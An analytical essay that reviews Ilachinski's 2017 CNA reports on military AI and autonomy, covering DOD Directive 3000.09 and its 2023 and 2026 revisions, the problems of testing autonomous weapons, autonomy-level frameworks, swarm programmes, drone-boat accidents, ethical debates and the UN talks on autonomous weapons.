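Ilachinski's case about testing depends on Directive 3000.09, which the October paper misdescribes as a ban on lethal fully autonomous weapons. The original text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), lets three groups of weapons go through ordinary approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they don't select people as targets
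- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

DOD did not ban the rest, though someone who stopped reading there could easily think so. The next paragraph requires those weapons to go through the senior review described earlier. Before development, the reviewers must confirm, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", that the design minimizes the risk of unintended attacks, and that the developers have a realistic test plan. Before fielding, the reviewers must check the test results.

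The mistake is common. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, corrects it and adds that the directive does not require a "human in the loop" either.

DOD replaced the text in January 2023 with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which kept the review and changed some of the details:

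| Provision | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Senior reviewers | Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman |
| Defensive weapons exempt from review | Supervised weapons protecting crewed bases and vehicles | Also supervised weapons protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | To give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
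| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| After fielding | Retest after any change to the system | Also monitor changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Waiver for urgent need | Covers everything except the legal review | Makes no exception for the legal review |

Another paragraph of the 2023 text still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews, so the last change matters less than it seems. Breaking Defense reported at the time that the revision imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

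Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials, questioned for months, declined to say whether DOD had approved any weapon. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether weapons are passing the review or whether it works much like a ban by discouraging developers from applying. Developers may also avoid the review by designing weapons to fit the exemptions.

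On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision of the directive. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, his memorandum gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required annual reviews afterwards to keep pace with AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the directive at the centre of a dispute over whether the government has adequate limits on AI in war. CSIS, NOTUS and the Arms Control Association all describe the order, not a finished revision.

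In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asks how DOD would reduce the risks if the revision speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits human judgment over the use of force. This is the conflict between Ilachinski's first two gaps, and DOD now has to resolve it in a single document.

### Four obstacles to testing

The 2012 directive requires weapons to work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries", and requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". They must do this through verification, which checks that engineers built the system as specified, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need. Ilachinski writes that existing practice does not allow for these demands. He bases this claim on four general reasons why autonomous systems are hard to test, and names no test programme that tried to meet the demands and failed.

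His first is the number of internal states a system can be in. To illustrate the problem, suppose that a weapon's behaviour depends on 20 independent yes-or-no conditions, such as whether its radio link works or whether it has detected a civilian vehicle. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. A simulation that takes one minute per case would need about two years to run them all, and field trials of an hour each would need about 120 years. With 40 conditions there are about 1.1 trillion cases, and a thousand computers running the one-minute simulation would need about 2,000 years.

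This problem affects all complicated software. The Defense Science Board wrote in a 2009 report that you cannot test a large information system well enough to be sure of getting what you wanted "and only what you wanted". It advised commanders to test in the field and to plan for operating with degraded systems. Ilachinski cites the report for the 91-month figure but not for this advice.

His second reason is that testers can't certify an autonomous system in isolation, because its behavior depends on weather, terrain, and other machines and people that may react to it. This again multiplies the number of cases to test. It also makes the count less useful, since nobody can list every condition on a battlefield.

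The third is emergent behaviour, which can appear even when each machine works as designed. For example, two drone boats might be programmed to stop and give way to any vessel ahead. If they met in a narrow channel, both would stop and neither would move again. Testing boats individually would never reveal the problem, however many were tested.

Ilachinski's fourth reason is operator trust. He points out that scripted tests of the machine can't measure trust, because it depends on the operator's training and experience. Too much trust can be as dangerous as too little. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board's later review found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. Patriot was automated rather than autonomous by Ilachinski's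 definition, so excessive trust is a risk with automated weapons too. Testers can measure trust by giving operators a mixture of correct and incorrect recommendations and counting how often they override each kind.

Systems that change with experience are also harder to test, because a test result applies only to the version that was tested. Ilachinski concludes that DOD would have to recertify such a system at intervals that depend on what it has been doing, and he calls existing practice "wholly inadequate" for this.

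But the 2012 directive already required new tests after any change to a weapon that had passed its initial operational test. Testers had to rerun earlier checks on the software, identify any new operating states and test the weapon's behaviour in each of them. Ilachinski doesn't mention this requirement. It would be unworkable for a weapon that rewrote its own network during a mission, because every mission would trigger new tests. Developers can avoid this by freezing the network before deployment, retraining it at base on data from the field and testing each new version before release. The weapon then adapts more slowly, which is a disadvantage if the enemy changes tactics every week.

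### Recommendation 6: sampling, bounding and monitoring

In Recommendation 6, Ilachinski asks DOD to develop new standards for testing and accrediting autonomous systems. He suggests borrowing practices from researchers who study complex systems and build agent-based models. Such a model could cheaply simulate thousands of encounters between drone boats and find the blocked channel before a live trial. DOD would also have to validate the model, since its results would only be as good as its account of the boats. Ilachinski doesn't say which of the researchers' practices would work for weapons.

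Engineers never test every case. They sample cases, limit what the system can do and monitor it in use. One could reply to Gap 2 that these methods make exhaustive testing unnecessary, but each has a different weakness.

With the 20 yes-or-no conditions above, eight well-chosen tests can cover every combination of any two conditions. These tests would catch a fault that appears only when, say, the radio fails at night, but could miss one that needs three conditions together, like the three failures in the Chicago airliner crash.

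Testers can use random sampling to estimate how often a weapon fails. If the weapon fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the weapon fails less than once in a thousand uses.

The calculation holds only if the trials are typical of the conditions in which the weapon will operate, and an enemy will look for conditions that the trials did not cover. The Go program KataGo had a weakness of this kind that ordinary games did not reveal. Ilachinski's argument is strongest here, because the directive requires weapons to work against adaptive adversaries. DOD would need testers who search for failures as an enemy would, as well as testers who estimate an average failure rate.

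Bounding a weapon's behavior removes some of the need to predict it. If a simple, separate device prevents a drone from firing outside a certain area or after a certain time, testers can check that device without knowing everything the drone's network might do. The drone can still attack the wrong target within those limits. Monitoring can reveal problems that testing missed, but it helps only if operators have time to react and a working link to the weapon, which jamming may cut.

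The 2023 directive combines all three methods by requiring realistic tests, limits on time and area, and monitoring after fielding. It also requires proof before fielding that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. By asking for "sufficient confidence", DOD accepted Ilachinski's point that tests can't guarantee what an autonomous weapon will do. The directive doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient, and leaves the minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the under secretary for research and engineering.

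### Testing guidance, staff cuts and drone-boat accidents

DOD has since carried out part of Recommendation 6. In December 2024 it issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and in February 2025 it issued a guidebook on testing them during development. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress also required DOD to develop a standardized framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

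DOD then reduced the staff available to apply the guidance. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support, expecting to save more than $300 million a year. Under the 2023 directive, this office oversees the standards for testing autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, approves test plans for major programmes and sets the rules for collecting data after fielding. The armed services still do their own testing, but the cut weakened the independent check on that work while DOD was trying to buy autonomous systems faster.

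Two accidents that Reuters reported in August 2025 illustrate what such testing finds. In a US Navy test off California that July, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The rival companies Saronic and BlackSea had built the boats. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, and rescuers recovered its captain from the water. A person familiar with the accidents blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from other suppliers. The Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers.

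The accidents support Ilachinski's warning that machines are harder to predict when they operate alongside people and other machines, but not his argument from AlphaGo, because nobody has traced the accidents to an inexplicable decision by a neural network. They look like failures to make different companies' products work together, which DOD could reduce by running more joint trials before putting people nearby.

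Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms, so it might not have covered the boats. A heavy, unarmed boat can still kill someone if it accelerates without warning, so testing rules that apply only to weapons don't cover all of the danger.

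## Defining autonomy, planning its use and the studies proposed

The third gap Ilachinski identifies in *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy* (2017) is that DOD has no agreed framework of terms and measures for classifying autonomous systems. How DOD classifies a drone boat, for example, determines whether a safety rule covers it. This gap is related to the fourth, the split between designers and planners, because he thinks nobody can say how autonomous a machine is without knowing what it is for.

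### One vehicle, two missions

Engineers have ranked autonomy on numbered scales since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels. Ilachinski lists them in the January report. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the human approves, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the human. (His list gives levels 6 and 7 the same definition, apparently a copying error. In the original scale, the computer at level 7 acts and then must tell the human.) The Air Force Research Laboratory later used 11 levels and NASA used eight.

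In the October paper he describes a typical scale from 0 to 10 and objects that it leaves out context. Suppose a drone boat can hold a course, avoid other vessels and return when its fuel runs low. The Navy sends it to map the seabed of an empty bay, where it works for twelve hours without contacting its operator. An observer might score it 9. The Navy then sends the same boat, with the same software, to look for smugglers in a crowded strait. It can't tell smugglers from fishing crews, so it calls the operator every few minutes, and the observer scores it 3. A more experienced operator might set clearer limits and get fewer calls, which would raise the score.

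Splitting the scale helps a little. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed scoring four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The boat in the strait would score well on the first and last but badly on analysis, so the Navy would at least know where it needs a person, although the scores would still change with the mission.

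Ilachinski agrees with the Defense Science Board's advice to abandon levels of autonomy altogether, which goes further than the example requires. Carmakers use levels from 0 to 5, and for most levels they must also state the roads, speeds and weather in which the level applies. DOD could similarly attach a mission and a set of conditions to each score, though this would work less well in war because an enemy can change the conditions on purpose.

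### ALFUS and the search for a framework

The most developed alternative was ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), which researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) presented in 2004. It scores the complexity of the mission, the complexity of the environment and the system's independence from its human operator. Users can combine the scores into a weighted average.

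Choosing the weights is a problem, because NIST supplied no objective way to do it. Take two invented boats, each scored out of 10:

| | Mission | Environment | Independence | Average, equal weights | Average, mission counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat A | 3 | 8 | 6 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Boat B | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

Boat A is more autonomous than Boat B when the weights are equal but less autonomous when the mission counts for half, so two offices could use ALFUS correctly and still disagree about which boat to buy.

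In the January report, Ilachinski makes other criticisms of ALFUS. Its three ten-point axes give 1,000 possible combinations, which may be too many to be useful. It has no standard way to break a mission into tasks. It also assumes that more autonomy is better, although a remotely controlled robot may be better than a fully autonomous one at disarming a bomb. This last objection seems the most serious, since a buyer who trusted the score could pay more for a worse machine.

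The Defense Science Board's own 2012 proposal was only a sketch. Under it, designers would consider who uses the autonomy, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander; when in a mission it operates, since landing and targeting may need different amounts; and what trade-offs it involves. For instance, a system that performs best on the expected mission may be brittle on an unexpected one.

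Ilachinski's recommendation changed during 2017. In the January summary, he proposed learning from ALFUS, whose development he already called "stalled", and developing the board's sketch. In October, he wrote that most proposed frameworks were either "far too shallow", like the board's sketch, or too general, like ALFUS. He now wanted a framework and a set of mission measures designed around people and machines working together.

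His opinion of the two frameworks had changed less than this suggests, because he had already called ALFUS "little more than a skeletal structure" in January's main text. He did drop the advice to build on them. He also overstated his case in October when he wrote that nobody had developed a framework specifically for DOD's requirements, because the board had written its sketch, though thin, for DOD's programme managers and developers.

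Two years later, there was still no agreed framework. In *An AI Framework for the Department of the Navy*, Lewis and Vavrichek (2019) drafted a plan for the Navy and Marine Corps that called for a widely accepted definition of AI and a classification of its types. They left both to the rest of the government, citing a NIST plan that listed terminology among the standards still needed. Their draft also uses its own terms inconsistently. It divides AI into systems "at rest", which exist only as software, and systems "in motion", such as robots, but then uses "at rest" for both.

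In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a CNA study for the Office of Naval Research, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) preferred "degree" of autonomy to "level" because they thought attempts to define levels impeded progress. They collected 565 questions about legal and ethical risk from nearly 200 documents and sorted them under 13 headings. A programme manager can turn a question into a contract requirement, and a commander can use it as a check before a mission.

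Stumborg and colleagues suggest defining difficult words in the same way. DOD's ethical principles require AI to be "traceable", which the department explains with other vague words such as "appropriate" and "transparent". They propose counting a system as traceable when an engineer can answer yes to 53 questions, such as whether the developers documented how long they keep the training data. They admit that a few of the questions also contain vague words.

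This is probably more useful to a programme than a universal framework, since two offices can agree on a requirement without agreeing on what autonomy is. It also weakens Gap 3. Ilachinski calls the missing vocabulary "a major impediment" but names no programme that failed for lack of it. No broader framework has since replaced the competing definitions, and DOD's directive on autonomous weapons still classifies these weapons by what the operator does.

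### Plans made for crewed vehicles

In Gap 4 Ilachinski argues that DOD usually fits unmanned systems into concepts of operations written for crewed ones, which imposes human limits the machines don't have. The October paper gives no example, but the January report mentions the nominal 12-hour limit on a pilot in a cockpit. If planners build a patrol around that limit, a drone replacing the pilot will return after 12 hours even if it could fly for 30. Planners may also keep it at a distance needed only to protect a crew.

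Uncrewed vehicles are still limited by the number of people available to support them. Ilachinski notes in the January report that drones like the Predator need few people to fly them but a much larger staff to plan missions, maintain the aircraft and analyse what they record. A plan to keep twice as many drones in the air could therefore face a shortage of analysts even if it had enough aircraft. He also thinks autonomy is as likely to raise the total cost of a system as to lower it.

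He describes four steps from research to new missions:

1. Researchers do basic work in fields such as image recognition and swarming, which advance at different speeds.
2. Developers work out how those fields contribute to a complete system, including its human operators.
3. The system goes through design, testing and purchase.
4. Analysts judge which capabilities are mature enough for which missions.

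For the fourth step, Ilachinski borrows a Defense Science Board table that sorts capabilities into those available now, soon and much later, and he calls it a "notional place-holder". The order of the steps is odd because it leaves the question of how to use a system until after its purchase, which is the problem Gap 4 describes. He says that the steps are "mutually entwined", but he doesn't explain how a mission planner would influence the research.

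Lewis and Vavrichek's draft instead has the Navy ask first which critical problems it faces and then which of them suit AI. They argue that successful military innovation has usually begun with a problem. This order seems better for most purchases, but it can miss uses that nobody imagined until the technology existed, which are the uses that interest Ilachinski most.

The Navy was already working on Gap 4 when the October paper came out. It had set up a squadron for unmanned underwater vehicles in September 2017, and squadrons for unmanned surface ships and aircraft followed. According to Stumborg and colleagues, these squadrons take the first vehicles of a new type and work out how to use them best before the fleet receives large numbers. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, described a plan he called a "hellscape", which would fill the Taiwan Strait with thousands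 of unmanned vessels and aircraft if China invaded. The plan depends on losing many of them, which rules out using crewed ships.

### Swarms in theory and in service

Ilachinski expects the largest changes to come from swarms, which he says can divide a task and work on its parts in parallel, act in several places at once, and finish a job even after losing some members.

To quantify the last advantage, suppose each of 20 drones has an 80 percent chance of reaching its target area, and the mission needs 12 of them. If the losses are independent, at least 12 will arrive about 99 percent of the time, while a single drone with the same odds fails one time in five. But the drones in a swarm often share software and radio links, so one jammer or programming error could stop all 20, and the calculation would no longer apply.

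Swarms are also difficult to control, because their behaviour is emergent and hard to derive from their members' rules. In the January report, Ilachinski describes an approach in which the operator calls a "play", as a sports coach would, and every robot knows its part. The operator then has to send fewer messages, but the plays must suit the situation.

He proposes three uses for swarms, and DOD has made uneven progress on them.

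The Air Force tested coordinated munitions in its Golden Horde programme, in which small bombs shared information and chose from a set of tactics. In the first test, in December 2020, the bombs found higher-priority targets, but a software loading error kept the new instructions from reaching their navigation systems. Later tests went better, and six bombs worked together in May 2021. The Air Force did not put the bomb into service, and moved the work towards simulation instead.

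**A surveillance network that repairs itself.** In October 2016 DOD released 103 tiny Perdix drones from three fighter aircraft and reported that they had shown "self-healing" behaviour. From 2021 the Navy's Task Force 59 linked unmanned boats and other sensors in the Middle East and used AI to alert human watchkeepers to unusual activity. This is the closest of the three to routine service, but a network of boats repairs itself only if the remaining boats move to cover a gap without being ordered to.

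The idea of a distributed jammer was less new than Ilachinski's phrase "largely untapped" implies. Navy budget documents describe NEMESIS, a project begun in 2014 to coordinate electronic warfare across many platforms. Its secrecy makes it hard to tell how much of it the Navy has fielded.

DOD has made more progress in buying large numbers of drones than in getting them to cooperate. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The press reported that only hundreds had been delivered by the deadline. In November 2024 DOD chose three companies, including L3Harris, to develop software that could coordinate hundreds or thousands of vehicles.

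In January 2026 DOD offered $100 million in prizes for technology that would let a commander direct a group of drones in plain language. It probably had no easy way to command a swarm yet, or it would have had little reason to offer the prize. The same month Hegseth announced Swarm Forge, a project in which combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI. This is close to what Ilachinski asked for under Gap 4.

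### Ethical questions and the case for a ban

The October paper has less than a page on ethics, and most of it is questions that Ilachinski leaves unanswered. He asks whether soldiers will fight alongside robots, whether robots can tell civilians from military targets and use proportionate force, whether an AI can recognise surrender, who is responsible for an unjustified killing, and how anyone can write subjective ethical standards into a machine. He then discusses a possible ban and concludes that its operational effect on American forces "obviously deserves attention".

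Recognising surrender has had little study. Stumborg and colleagues considered it clearly important but found it in only two of the documents they searched. They insist that a machine can't be accountable under the law of war, so a person must be accountable for every component at every moment. They point out that this becomes harder as DOD moves towards assembling sensors and weapons from whatever is available at the last minute.

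Ilachinski also retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army soldier who writes about autonomous weapons. In Afghanistan, a young girl scouted his squad's position for the Taliban. The squad could legally have shot her, but they agreed it would be wrong and held their fire. A machine built only to obey the law of war might have fired. Its designers could give it stricter rules, but they would have to anticipate the case, and the machine would have to recognise a child.

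Ilachinski cites the open letter of July 2015, in which over 1,000 AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, but he doesn't give its argument. The signatories warned of an arms race and argued that, because autonomous weapons need no rare materials, they would become cheap and spread to terrorists, dictators and warlords. This argument gets stronger as the weapons improve. A machine that could reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, for example, could also pick out members of an ethnic group for a warlord. Most of Ilachinski's questions, by contrast, are about whether the weapons will work well enough.

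Ilachinski's proposed study of a ban on autonomous weapons covers only half of the question. A ban would constrain American missions, but if it worked it would also reduce the number of autonomous weapons aimed at American forces. The best objection is that a ban would be hard to enforce. A weapon that waits for approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their software, which inspectors can't see from outside, so a country that obeyed the ban could face an enemy that had cheated. DOD would still need to estimate both effects.

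In *Redefining Human Control*, a 2018 CNA report, Lewis argued that diplomats concentrated too much on whether a human makes the final decision to fire. People also exercise control earlier, when they choose where a weapon may operate and check who is there. The case of the USS Vincennes, which Lewis and Vavrichek cite as a warning about automation and system design, shows why control over the final decision is not enough. In 1988 the cruiser's captain authorised the shot that destroyed an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, after his crew had mistaken the airliner for a fighter.

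This argument supports adding safeguards but gives little reason to remove the last human decision, which might still catch an error that earlier checks missed. Stumborg and colleagues likewise conclude that neither the American standard of human judgment nor the "meaningful human control" that campaigners prefer is sufficient. One of their reasons is weak. They note that their questions fell under 13 headings, not just those two, but the number depends on how they sorted the questions and can't show which safeguards prevent deaths.

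### The UN talks

Ilachinski writes that 123 nations "voted" in December 2016 to convene government experts on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The experts first met in November 2017, after an earlier session was cancelled for lack of money. In 2019 the member states adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons.

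Since 2023 the group has had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement. Its working text would prohibit weapons that nobody can use lawfully and restrict the others. In September 2025, 42 countries said the text was ready to be a basis for negotiations. More than 150 countries supported a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject later that year. The United States and Russia voted against it, though the United States had backed similar resolutions in 2023 and 2024.

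The group's mandate runs to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, due on 16 to 20 November 2026 in Geneva. The UN Secretary-General had asked for a binding treaty by the end of that year. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force when the conference was due to open, and a new protocol would bind only the countries that accepted it. The experts' meetings, which Ilachinski thought in 2017 might lead to a ban, had continued for nine years by the time of the conference.

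### What became of the recommendations

Apart from the studies on commercial dialogue, testing and training data, Ilachinski recommends nine. They fall into five groups by purpose:

| Purpose | Recommended studies | Later work on the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| Describe and measure autonomy | Framework (2), measures of effectiveness and performance (3) | CNA's 565 questions, which cover risk but not how well a system performs |
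| Try out behaviour and tactics | Simulation (4), wargames (5), integration into forces (9) | The Navy's development squadrons and DOD's Swarm Forge |
| Divide work between people and machines | Collaboration (8) | A CNA study of human-machine teaming for the Navy in 2019 |
| Find weaknesses and limits | Cyber security (10), ethical concerns and a possible ban (11) | Lewis's 2018 report and CNA's 2021 study, neither of which sets out to measure what a ban would cost militarily |
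| Look beyond autonomous weapons | Other uses of AI (12) | The 2019 Navy draft, which includes maintenance, recruitment and disaster relief |

Ilachinski's January report illustrates collaboration with a 2005 chess tournament open to any mix of people and computers. Two amateurs with three ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had machines, because the amateurs had a better method of working with the computers. Lewis and Vavrichek also expected some of the Navy's greatest gains to come from teams of people and machines. Chess is a less encouraging example now, since programs have improved so much that a human partner adds little. DOD would have to find out task by task whether the person still helps.

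The cyber recommendation concerns a trade-off. An autonomous drone can continue its mission when an enemy jams its radio link, but its operators may find it harder to notice hidden malicious software. Ilachinski mentions a virus that recorded keystrokes on drone-control computers at an Air Force base in Nevada in 2011. Stumborg and colleagues address part of this risk by asking for records of where a system's data, software and hardware came from and who changed them.

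Nothing in this later work shows that the October paper led to it. The 2019 Navy draft resembles the paper in several places, for example on the speed of commercial research and the need for new tests. But Lewis and Vavrichek name four CNA reports and one unfinished study as particularly useful, and none is by Ilachinski. One of them, Lewis's *Insights for the Third Offset*, came out a month before the October paper and could account for much of the resemblance. The same report is the only CNA work among the documents that supplied the 2021 study's questions.

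Colleagues may still have shared ideas without citing them. Broyles approved both the October paper and the 2021 study, and Lewis was a contact on CNA's flyer for the twelve recommendations. But the Navy's request for the 2019 draft had a separate origin. DOD had told each service to write its own addition to the department's AI strategy, and the Chief of Naval Operations wanted a single plan for the Navy and Marine Corps instead.
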